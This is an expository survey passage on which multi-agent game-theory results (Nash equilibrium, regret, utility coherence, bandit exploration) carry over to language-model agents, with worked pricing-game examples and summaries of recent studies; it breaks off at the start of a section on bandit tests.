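# Which results of multi-agent game theory carry over to language-model agents

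## Simple agent models, language-model agents and the question of transfer

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each participant's choice depends on what the others choose. Its theorems cover which outcomes are stable, how players learn from experience, and how to write rules under which selfish players produce a good result. Most of these theorems concern agents with a short mathematical description, such as a player who always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have been using large language models (LLMs) as agents in games, markets and negotiations. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and as an agent it reads a description of the situation and writes down what to do. Nobody has a short description of how such an agent chooses. A theorem transfers if its guarantee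 still holds, exactly or approximately, when LLM agents replace the simple ones.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

*Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines a game in normal form as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function that gives each player a number for every combination of strategies. Suppose two shops sell the same product and each must set a high or low price. The table gives shop A's payoff first and shop B's second.

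| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| A prices high | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A prices low | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do. If B prices high, A earns 3 from a high price and 4 from a low one, and if B prices low, A earns 0 from a high price and 1 from a low one. A low price is therefore A's best response whatever B does, and by symmetry the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. This game has exactly one, in which both shops price low and earn 1 each. They would earn 3 each if both priced high, but neither can bring that about alone. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

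Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and the payoff that counts is then the average over all combinations, weighted by their probabilities. If both shops toss a fair coin, each cell of the table comes up a quarter of the time and A expects (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2. In symbols, a profile of strategies σ* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy σᵢ,

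$$U_i(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;U_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}^*),$$

where U is expected payoff and the subscript −i stands for everyone except i.

### Regret

Equilibrium describes a resting point. To describe how well a player does on the way there, theorists use regret: how much worse an agent did over time than the best single fixed action would have done in hindsight. If the agent played a₁, …, a_T over T rounds while its opponent played b₁, …, b_T, its regret is

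$$R_T=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a,b_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(a_t,b_t).$$

Four rounds of the pricing game show how the sum works.

| Round | A's price | B's price | A earned | "Always high" would have earned | "Always low" would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | high | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | high | low | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | low | high | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | low | low | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | | 8 | 6 | 10 |

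The best fixed action was the low price, which would have earned A 10, so A's regret is 10 − 8 = 2, or 0.5 per round. In this game, whatever B does, a high price earns A exactly 1 less than a low price would have, so A's regret always equals the number of rounds in which it priced high. Therefore, if A's average regret goes to zero, so does the share of rounds in which A prices high.

The formula holds B's behaviour fixed, so high earnings don't imply low regret. Two shops that always price high each earn 3 a round, three times the equilibrium payoff. Each still has a regret of 1 per round, because a low price would have earned 4 against the prices its rival actually set.

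### The agents that theorems assume

Five models of how an agent chooses account for most of the results that researchers have tried to carry over to LLMs.

An expected-utility maximiser holds beliefs about what others will do and picks the action with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) describes this as the standard agent of economic theory. If shop A thinks that shop B will price high with probability p, it expects 3p from a high price and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 from a low one, so it prices low whatever p is.

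An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round goes to zero against any sequence of payoffs, whatever procedure it uses. Many procedures achieve this. One keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After every round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with what the action earned or would have earned.

A Q-learner, by contrast, is a specific algorithm that estimates what each action is worth. After each round, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took by a small step towards the reward it received. With a step size of 0.1, an estimate of 2 for the high price becomes 2.1 after a payoff of 3. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. The full version keeps separate estimates for each situation, such as the previous round's prices, and adds the estimated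 value of the next situation to the reward.

The Bayesian learner starts with probabilities over the strategies its opponent might be using and revises them by Bayes' rule as it observes the opponent's moves. Suppose A thinks it equally likely that B prices high 90% of the time or 20% of the time. If B then prices high once, the probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. In the classical theory, the learner then plays an exact best response to its revised beliefs.

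Finally there is the quantal responder, for whom better actions are likelier but not certain. In the usual version the probability of an action a is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda U(a')}},$$

where λ measures how sensitive the agent is to payoffs. At λ = 0 it chooses at random. In the pricing game, where the low price is always better by 1, it prices low 73% of the time at λ = 1 and more than 99% of the time at λ = 5. Economists introduced this model to fit the choices of human subjects in experiments, who make mistakes, but make cheap ones more often than expensive ones.

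### Language-model agents

An LLM agent consists of a language model, its prompt, its memory of past interaction and any tools, and it chooses actions over time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describes it as an LLM plus a harness, which is ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and keeps track of state. When this code imposes a fixed procedure on how the model reasons or acts, researchers often call it a scaffold.

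The model on its own has no memory. It maps a text to a probability distribution over continuations, and anything that has happened since training has to reach it through the prompt. In a repeated pricing game, the code around the model therefore pastes the record of past rounds into each new prompt. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives the usual definition of a strategy in a repeated game as a function from every possible history of play to a probability distribution over the agent's own actions. A model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt template and the history in its prompt is such a function. But the model outputs text, and Hao and colleagues point out that the set of possible texts is combinatorial and open-ended, so someone has to decide which texts count as the action "high" and which as "low".

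LLM agents learn in two ways. The first is through changes to their weights, the billions of numbers inside the network. Developers set the weights in pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and adjust them in finetuning, which may include reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The second is in-context learning, where the contents of the prompt change the model's behaviour but not its weights. In most repeated-game experiments, only in-context learning happens during play. A Q-learner updates its table after every round, whereas an LLM agent keeps the same weights throughout and only the transcript it reads gets longer.

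Some systems mix the two. Hao and colleagues describe SPIRAL, a training method in which two LLM agents play zero-sum language games against each other while reinforcement learning continually updates their weights. Such a system is closer to the learners of the older theory, though its behaviour is not necessarily more stable. Most theorems about learning in games guarantee convergence, but van Duijn and colleagues warn that agents with dynamic prompts or weights need extra care to reach stable behaviour, and that few published works report such convergence.

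### Grounds for doubt

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn from rewards in a shared environment, have found many ways to get agents out of social dilemmas: payments between agents, binding contracts, reputation and punishment, and built-in dispositions such as an aversion to inequality. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a widely cited research agenda with more than 200 open questions, calls it unclear how far these findings apply to LLM agents and lists four differences. LLMs have implicit rather than explicit objective functions, and they learn mainly by predicting text rather than by reinforcement. Human-generated data is a large part of what LLMs learn from, compared with a small part for the older agents, and this leaves LLMs with many human cognitive biases.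 LLMs are also far larger.

These differences affect some theorems more than others. Size matters least, because no theorem about how players behave depends on the number of parameters, though the older training algorithms do take a lot of compute to run on an LLM. Human-like biases are a problem for theorems about perfect maximisers, but much less so for theorems about quantal responders, which were modelled on fallible people.

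Pretraining raises a subtler difficulty because it changes where the agents start. A Q-learner typically enters the pricing game with an uninformative table, while an LLM has already been trained on text about prisoner's dilemmas. Anwar and colleagues expect this to produce different learning dynamics and possibly different equilibria. The difference in starting points is a problem for theorems whose results depend on where the players start, but not for those that guarantee convergence from any starting point. The contrast in training methods has narrowed since 2024, because developers now finetune LLMs with reinforcement learning, sometimes in self-play, where all players run on the same model.

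The implicit objective is the most serious of the four, but again only for some results. It doesn't undermine results about regret, because regret is calculated from payoffs the analyst specifies, and an agent can have low regret without wanting anything. But a mechanism, which is a set of rules for turning what participants report or do into outcomes and payments, depends on participants responding to the payments. Classical mechanism design assumes that each participant has a fixed type, which determines how much it values each outcome. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) objects that the same model ranks outcomes differently under different prompts. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that some models stay generous in a game of shared contributions even when prompted to be selfish.

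Hadfield and Koh (2025) raise a similar worry in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a handbook chapter for economists, although they start from a reason to expect standard models to fit. Economists model people as optimisers, and developers build AI systems by optimisation. But although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They compare this to an incomplete contract, since a developer can no more specify a reward for every contingency than an employer can specify every duty. They cite experiments in which LLMs behave like expected-utility maximisers, but still advise against simply relabelling the humans in existing models as AI agents, because the evidence is thin and soon out of date, training can have unintended effects, and small differences between agents can grow large in equilibrium.

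The pricing game illustrates the last of these reasons. If both shops follow the rule "price high until someone prices low, then price low forever" and never slip, each earns 3 per round. Suppose instead that each shop accidentally prices low in 1% of rounds. An evaluation of either shop alone would show it following its rule 99% of the time, but the chance that neither slips in 100 rounds is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In about seven cases out of eight, then, high prices collapse for good within 100 rounds.

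In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) doubt that many systems of interacting LLMs are multi-agent systems in the traditional sense. Developers mostly train LLMs alone, to answer users, and then make them cooperate through prompts that script their roles or through a central program that passes messages between them. Several such systems amount to a majority vote among copies, which have no separate interests, so theorems about strategic agents reveal little about them. La Malfa and colleagues also criticize work on LLM agents for neglecting timing. They found only 22 works that model or discuss agents acting asynchronously, in a literature that one list puts at more than 1,400 articles. Most theorems about repeated games assume that everyone moves at once in each round, which is true of laboratory experiments by design but may not be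 true of agents trading on the open internet.

La Malfa and colleagues also object that LLMs give varying answers to the same prompt, often even at settings meant to remove randomness. They rightly see this as a problem for safety procedures that must run the same way every time, but it matters less here because game theory has allowed for random strategies from the start. Variation hurts only those guarantees that need a particular action with certainty, as with the unforgiving pricing rule above.

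### What transfer requires

A theorem about agents has the form "if the players satisfy these conditions, this outcome follows". The conditions limit how the players behave. They rarely mention what produces the behaviour. The argument that a shop with vanishing regret must stop pricing high used the payoff table and the definition of regret and nothing else, so it covers a Q-learner, a human manager and an LLM agent alike. It also holds approximately: an LLM agent with an average regret of 0.05 over 1,000 rounds priced high in exactly 50 of them. To apply the result, one has to measure the agent's regret, and one does not have to understand the neural network. (Measured regret is the subject of a later section.)

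This gives theory a practical advantage over plain observation. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, names three current ways to predict what powerful AI systems will do: extrapolate from existing models, compute equilibrium strategies for players with unlimited computing power, or compute optimal strategies for players with limited power. Extrapolation must be redone for every new model, whereas a theorem's conclusion follows for any new model that meets its conditions. Some conditions are harder to test than others, though. We can check from a transcript whether a model had low regret over 1,000 particular rounds, but low regret against any sequence of payoffs is harder to test because it covers infinitely many games that nobody has run.

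When researchers put LLM agents into a setting for which a theorem exists, three cases are worth keeping apart.

A result can carry over because the agents satisfy its conditions, or weaker ones from which it still follows. A classical theorem shows that Bayesian learners who play exact best responses come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens. LLMs do not play exact best responses, so Kang treats them as posterior samplers, which draw one guess about their opponent at random, in proportion to how plausible they find each guess, and respond to that. He proves that their play still approaches equilibrium under further assumptions, which exclude games such as rock-paper-scissors. Whether a given model meets these conditions without a scaffold that enforces the sampling has to be tested empirically.

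In another case, the result fails because its conditions do not hold. An LLM shop that keeps its price high out of a general habit of cooperation has an average regret of 1, and prices never fall. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that found similar behaviour, in which LLMs departed from best responses and cooperated more than people do in prisoner's dilemmas. It concludes that LLMs rely more on the meaning of the situation as described than on the incentives. Such a failure can still be useful because it shows which condition needs replacing. *The Deterministic Horizon*, for instance, proposes a model of an agent that plans only a limited number of steps ahead, has a measurable error rate within that horizon, and has values that depend on its prompt.

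In the remaining case, the predicted outcome appears but for a different reason, which makes it easy to misread. In the theory of repeated games, the threat of retaliation can keep rivals' prices high. A shop that undercuts its rival gains 1 today but, if the rival retaliates, loses 2 in every later round. Simple pricing algorithms also arrive at high prices, but Hadfield and Koh report work that traces these prices to insufficient exploration. The algorithms give up on low prices too early to learn what they would have earned. In one of these studies, forcing the algorithms to explore more pushed prices back towards the competitive level. A regulator who blamed retaliation might try to hide the shops' prices from each other, which would not address the lack of exploration.

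LLM agents add a further possible reason, because economics textbooks are part of their training data. A model may price low in the table above because it recognises a prisoner's dilemma and reproduces the textbook answer. Its regret in that game is zero, and the conclusion about prices holds for that game, but this doesn't make it a no-regret learner. A small change to the payoffs can show the difference. If each shop earns 2 more from a high price, the high price becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A no-regret learner will switch to the high price, but an agent repeating the standard answer may keep pricing low.

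*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) studies whether LLM agents settle into equilibria when they share a network or compete over quantities in a market, and notes that its results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model. A finding that the conditions of a theorem hold therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and the conditions need to be tested again even if only the system prompt changes.

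## Whether language-model agents have stable preferences and act on their beliefs

Anyone who models an agent with a payoff table assumes that the agent ranks the possible outcomes in a fixed way and acts on that ranking. Nearly every theorem about strategic agents relies on this assumption, except for results about regret, where the analyst supplies the payoffs. When an LLM runs a shop, the payoffs usually come from whoever wrote the prompt. The model's choices may follow those payoffs, some other stable ranking, or no stable ranking.

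### What the assumption says

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook conditions for describing an agent's preferences with utilities. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. If preferences over a finite list of outcomes meet both conditions, each outcome x can be assigned a number U(x), its utility, so that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y.

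A ranking doesn't settle what the agent does when it is unsure of the outcome. For that, theorists add the expected utility property. The value of a lottery L, which is a gamble over outcomes o with probabilities P(o), equals the average utility of its outcomes:

$$U(L)=\sum_{o}P(o)\,U(o).$$

In the pricing game, an agent gets a utility of 4 from undercutting its rival, 3 if both charge high prices and 1 if both charge low prices. A coin toss between undercutting and both charging low prices is therefore worth 2.5, so the agent would prefer a certain 3. If undercutting were worth 10, the ranking of the outcomes would stay the same, but the coin toss would be worth 5.5 and the agent would choose it. To predict how an agent will respond to opponents who randomise, we need to know the sizes of its utilities as well as their order.

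Now suppose an LLM shop prefers undercutting to high prices all round, high prices all round to low prices all round, and low prices all round to undercutting. These preferences form a cycle, so no three numbers can represent them, and the agent's choice depends on the order in which it compares the options. If it compares undercutting with high prices, and then the winner with low prices, it chooses low prices. If it starts with high and low prices, it ends up choosing undercutting, and if it starts with low prices and undercutting, it ends up choosing high prices. Since it could choose any of the three, the theory can't predict its choice.

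A reversal between prompts is harder to spot, because each ranking is coherent on its own. Suppose the shop ranks undercutting its rival first when the prompt mentions quarterly profit, but ranks both shops charging high prices first when the prompt describes the rival as a neighbour. Under the profit prompt, the shop's best response is a low price whatever the rival charges. Under the neighbour prompt, its best response is to match the rival's price, so the game has two equilibria and prices may stay high. An analyst who measured the shop's preferences under the profit prompt would wrongly rule out high prices.

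### Coherent utilities and their critics

Economists test whether an agent's preferences are coherent by observing its purchases. If an agent buys basket X when basket Y costs less, and on another day buys Y when X costs less, no utility function in which more is better fits both purchases. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen et al., 2023) tested whether GPT models' choices are consistent with utility maximisation. Mazeika and colleagues count it among several studies in which LLMs chose rationally in small, constrained tasks, such as a few budget allocations.

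They wanted a broader test. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 LLMs to choose between pairs of them, with the options in both orders. To allow for inconsistent answers, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

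$$\Phi(d)\quad\text{with}\quad d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},$$

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time. If the formula fits well, one ranking explains most of the model's choices.

The fit was better for larger models. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of all triples of outcomes, compared with a quarter for an agent that answered by tossing coins. Larger models also came closer to the expected utility property when the options included gambles. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the answer with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. So the utilities predicted free answers much less reliably than they described forced choices.

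The robustness checks behind this finding varied the wording, the language and the labels of the options, but not the model's task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models, asking each question either plainly or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates, such as how much money equals one life saved, varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and two contexts typically differed by a factor of about 1.55. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 8B, the smallest model, was the least, so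 coherence within one context does not guarantee stability across contexts.

Predictions that depend only on how an agent ranks very different outcomes should therefore hold up better when the context changes than predictions that depend on how much it values each outcome. For example, an agent should accept a gamble with a possible gain G and a possible loss S if the probability of winning exceeds S/(S + G). If the agent gives the gain and the loss equal weight, this threshold is 50%. If a new context multiplies the weight of the gain by 2.47, the threshold drops to 29%.

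An LLM that shops on someone's behalf also has to estimate that person's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are consistent with each other. A model that judges that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should also judge that $10 makes the person indifferent to swapping them. The researchers conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers.

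Even coherent preferences are of little use to a mechanism designer if they don't affect behaviour, since a mechanism works by attaching outcomes to actions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences affect behaviour in seven models. Utilities fitted by the same method predicted 94% of the models' held-out choices. The researchers then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that, if it won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome it had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Blind LLM judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

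The models could have written better, because work written under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The sponsor also had some effect, since harmful causes led to worse work. But rewards based on preferences that showed up clearly in forced choices did not improve the writing. Setting one of two prices is closer to a forced choice than to writing an essay, so the result is more troubling for contracts that pay for effort than for the pricing game.

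### Choices under risk

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 LLMs and 360 people the same choices between two gambles. They varied the order of the gambles, whether the amounts were gains or losses, whether the prompt stated the probabilities or listed past payoffs, and whether the model had to explain its choice. Their benchmark was an agent that always chooses the gamble with the higher expected payoff.

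The frontier models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, correlated with the benchmark at 0.86 to 1, and order and framing hardly affected them. Conversational models' choices correlated with it at less than 0.5 and changed a lot with both order and framing. For people the correlation was only 0.14, probably because the experiment used gambles that tend to make people depart from the benchmark.

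The benchmark is stricter than expected utility theory, because a risk-averse agent can turn down the higher expected payoff and still maximise expected utility. But conversational models often changed their choice when the two gambles swapped places on the page, which no utility function over payoffs explains.

Kang cites this experiment among his reasons for modelling LLM agents as samplers instead of expected-utility maximisers. The results support that choice for conversational models but count against it for frontier reasoning models, at least when the prompt states the probabilities. In a repeated game, however, an agent often has to learn from past outcomes. When Ge and colleagues replaced the probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, conversational models and most of the smaller open reasoning models moved far from the benchmark, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved little.

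### Stated beliefs and actual decisions

A best response depends on beliefs as well as preferences, and the easiest way to find out what an LLM believes is to ask it. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a check on the answers that works without knowing the agent's utility function. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease only in one group. If that group turns out to be sick more often, the model acted on information that its figure of 30% left out. Formally, given the stated probability p, the action a should carry no further information about the true state θ:

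$$a\perp\theta\mid p.$$

As p rises, choices must also shift towards actions that do better when the disease is present. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent who violates either condition cannot be a noisy utility maximiser who believes the stated number. The proof covers quantal responders, who make random mistakes, so such mistakes cannot explain a violation.

Researchers asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations, using four medical tasks and four models or reasoning settings. All 16 combinations failed the information test, but by different amounts. Adding the model's action to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Only one combination clearly violated the condition on the direction of choices.

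When a model's actions don't match the probability it states, it may have no coherent belief, or the stated number may report its belief imperfectly. In capable models, the evidence favours imperfect reporting. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine LLMs 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas (kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments). Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They tested whether one hidden number per case could predict all of a model's answers.

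For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of a model's answers ranked its other answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of that predictive power. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt called the action a bet than when it described the same trade-off in terms of how bad each of two errors would be. The strongest models showed little of this framing effect.

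A model's belief depends partly on the reasoning it produces in a particular run. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers. Two copies of one model in self-play can therefore start from the same prompt and reach different beliefs about the game.

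Given a model's beliefs, researchers can infer its preferences from its decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the relative weights on missed diagnoses, false diagnoses and deferrals that best explain each model's choices. Many models chose fairly consistently with the estimated weights, but all of them struggled to describe those weights or to adopt different ones specified in the prompt. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this result as a tendency of LLMs to revert to their own preferences. An experimenter who writes payoffs into a prompt therefore can't assume that the model acts on them.

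### What post-training changes

Some of these preferences probably come from post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor (a base model) into an assistant (an aligned model), partly by rewarding responses that human raters approve of. In a standard version, the ideal result of training is a model that gives response x the probability

$$\pi^*(x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where π₀ is the base model's probability, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a base model predicts cooperation 70% of the time and retaliation 30%, and raters' approval gives cooperation a reward that is higher by 1. At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4, and the probability of retaliation falls to about 5.5%.

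Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their aligned versions predicted human play. They collected 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to the available moves. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. However, the aligned model predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Within bargaining, aligned models also predicted better in the first round, but they predicted worse from the second round on.

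Shapira and colleagues explain this by a bias towards how people ought to play. The bias improves predictions in one-shot games, where people's choices are fairly close to equilibrium. In those games, the aligned models' predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, against 0.28 for base models. The bias makes predictions worse in games with several rounds, where people bluff and bear grudges. The experiment measured prediction, so it doesn't show how aligned models themselves play. But an agent that underestimates how often people retaliate will choose badly against them, even if it has the right payoffs.

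Ge and colleagues found that, within the same families of open models, versions trained for mathematical reasoning were much closer to the expected-payoff benchmark than conversational versions. They found no systematic effect from preference training, which is a separate stage. Two aligned models can therefore treat payoffs very differently, depending on what else their post-training included.

### Three faults and their repairs

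Suppose an LLM sets a shop's price, and its prompt tells it to maximise profit. It keeps the price high even though a low price always earns more. The LLM may have no stable preference, it may have a stable preference for something other than profit, or it may be pursuing profit badly. Each problem needs a different fix, but the transcript looks the same in all three cases.

If the shop has no stable preference, its answer will change when someone rewords the prompt, swaps the options or embeds the decision in another task, so no single payoff table describes it across those settings. It helps to measure preferences under the exact prompt the agent will use. Trhlik and colleagues similarly recommend reporting preferences together with the framing that produced them. Switching to a reasoning model may also help if the instability comes from the order of options or from gain and loss framing.

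If a shop has a stable preference for something other than its own profit, the game needs a new payoff table. For example, a shop that also cares about its rival might add a fraction w of the rival's payoff to its own. Against a rival that prices high, a high price is then worth 3 + 3w and a low one 4. Against a rival that prices low, a high price is worth 4w and a low one 1 + w. In both cases the high price is better once w exceeds 1/3. A theorist who uses these payoffs then correctly predicts high prices, so the original error was in the payoff table, not the theory.

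The new payoffs have to come from observed choices, as in the medical study by Yamin and colleagues, and they have to predict choices in games not used in the estimate. Otherwise they explain nothing, because a utility function that can change from case to case fits any behaviour. A developer who needs the agent to pursue the stated payoffs must change the agent instead, and the medical results suggest that an instruction may not be enough. Mazeika and colleagues propose changing the utilities directly, and they reduced a model's political bias, including in new scenarios, by matching its utilities to those of a simulated citizens' assembly.

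An agent's failure to pursue a goal well is easiest to see when the goal is obvious. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), people and six LLMs played rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program repeated its move after a loss, and after a win switched to the move it had just beaten. People exploited this and on average won 6.4 more rounds than they lost. The LLMs lost 6.4 more than they won, although they beat another program by a wider margin than people did.

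Training can repair some of this. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, worked with six small models on decisions with two possible errors. If acting needlessly costs c_FP and failing to act when needed costs c_FN, an agent should act when its probability for the event is at least

$$p^*=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

For example, if unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, support is the better choice when the probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the prompt asked for only an answer, a quarter to a half of the models' decisions contradicted the probability they had stated. The models also stated different probabilities when costs were given, even though the evidence was the same.

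In the three strongest models, step-by-step prompts cut the contradictions to between 5% and 8%, and finetuning on worked calculations cut them below 2% for familiar kinds of problem. The finetuned models handled new subject areas well, but new ways of describing payoffs less well. When tested on a whole class of descriptions left out of training, three of the six finetuned models did worse than their original versions did with step-by-step prompts. When the original models answered without reasoning first, they correctly identified which costs the prompt had left out, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Finetuning them to answer this way raised the figure to at least 85%.

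Changing the payoffs helps distinguish an unusual preference from mistakes in pursuing an ordinary one. A shop with w = 0.5 assigns a value of 4.5 to both shops pricing high, so against a rival that prices high, it should switch to a low price once undercutting pays more than 4.5. A profit-maximising shop that makes mistakes has no such switching point and should price high less and less often as the mistake loses it more profit. The distinction matters because better calculation makes a fair-minded shop act fairly more reliably but does not turn it into a profit maximiser.

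A scaffold can avoid both problems by prompting the model for its beliefs before showing it the payoffs, then using ordinary code to compute the most profitable price. The model then only forecasts, and any theorem about utility maximisers applies to the model and the code together.

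## Exploration by a single agent in bandit problems

Ordinary code can compute the most profitable price only if somebody knows roughly what each price would earn. An agent that doesn't know has to try different prices, and every trial of a poor one costs money. Theorists study this trade-off between exploration (gathering information) and exploitation (using it) in the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. The problem is a simple test of whether an LLM can learn from its own experience because it involves no opponents.

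### The cost of pure exploitation

In a stochastic bandit, an agent chooses one of K actions, called arms, in each of T rounds. Each arm a pays a random reward with a fixed mean μₐ. The agent doesn't know the means and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. If μ* is the highest mean, the agent's regret is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

This is the earlier definition of regret, but with mean rewards instead of the rewards that actually occurred. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) describes many variants of the bandit problem, including adversarial bandits, which belong to the later section on no-regret learning.

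Suppose a shop shows each visitor one of two adverts. Advert A leads to a sale 60% of the time and advert B 50% of the time, but the shop doesn't know these rates. A greedy agent tries each advert once and from then on shows whichever has the better average. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that the first visitor to see A buys nothing and the first to see B buys something. A's average is then 0, while B's stays above 0 because it includes a sale, so the agent never shows A again.

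In those runs the shop loses 0.1 sales per round on average, so across all runs the greedy agent's expected regret is at least about 0.02 per round. Total regret therefore grows linearly with T. More rounds don't help, because the agent collects new data only about B.

Occasional random choices only partly solve this problem. If the agent picks an advert at random in 10% of rounds, it will eventually learn that A is better, but it will still show B in 5% of rounds and lose an average of 0.005 sales per round for as long as it runs. For total lost sales to grow more slowly than linearly, the agent has to explore less as it learns more.

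### UCB and Thompson sampling

The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, gives each arm a score and picks the arm with the highest one. In a standard version the score after t rounds is

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where the first term is the arm's average reward so far and Nₐ is the number of times the agent has chosen it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the agent tries the arm and slowly grows when the agent neglects it.

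Suppose that after four rounds A has failed in its only trial and B has sold in two of three. A's score is 0 + √(2 ln 4) = 1.67, and B's is 0.67 + √(2 ln 4 / 3) = 1.63. UCB shows A next, although the greedy agent would never show it again.

The bonus is large enough that an arm's true mean rarely differs from its observed average by more than the bonus. When that holds, the best arm scores at least μ*, and an arm whose mean is lower by Δ scores at most μ* − Δ plus twice its bonus. UCB can therefore choose the worse arm only while twice the bonus is at least Δ. Solving for Nₐ gives at most 8 ln T / Δ² choices, each costing Δ, so the regret from that arm is at most about

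$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta}.$$

Over a million visitors, this limits the shop's expected regret to about 1,100 sales, whereas the greedy agent's is at least 20,000.

Thompson sampling gets logarithmic regret in a different way. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and picks the arm with the highest draw. If the shop started out thinking all success rates equally likely, then after the same four rounds it would show A with probability 20%. As the data accumulate, the distributions narrow and the worse arm wins the draw less and less often. (Kang's posterior samplers apply the same idea to guesses about an opponent.)

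Short experiments can't test these bounds directly. Over 1,000 rounds, the formula gives an upper bound of about 550 on the shop's regret, but even an agent that always showed B would have a regret of 100. Researchers who test LLMs over 50 or 100 rounds therefore look for behaviour that would lead to linear regret if it continued.

### The first tests

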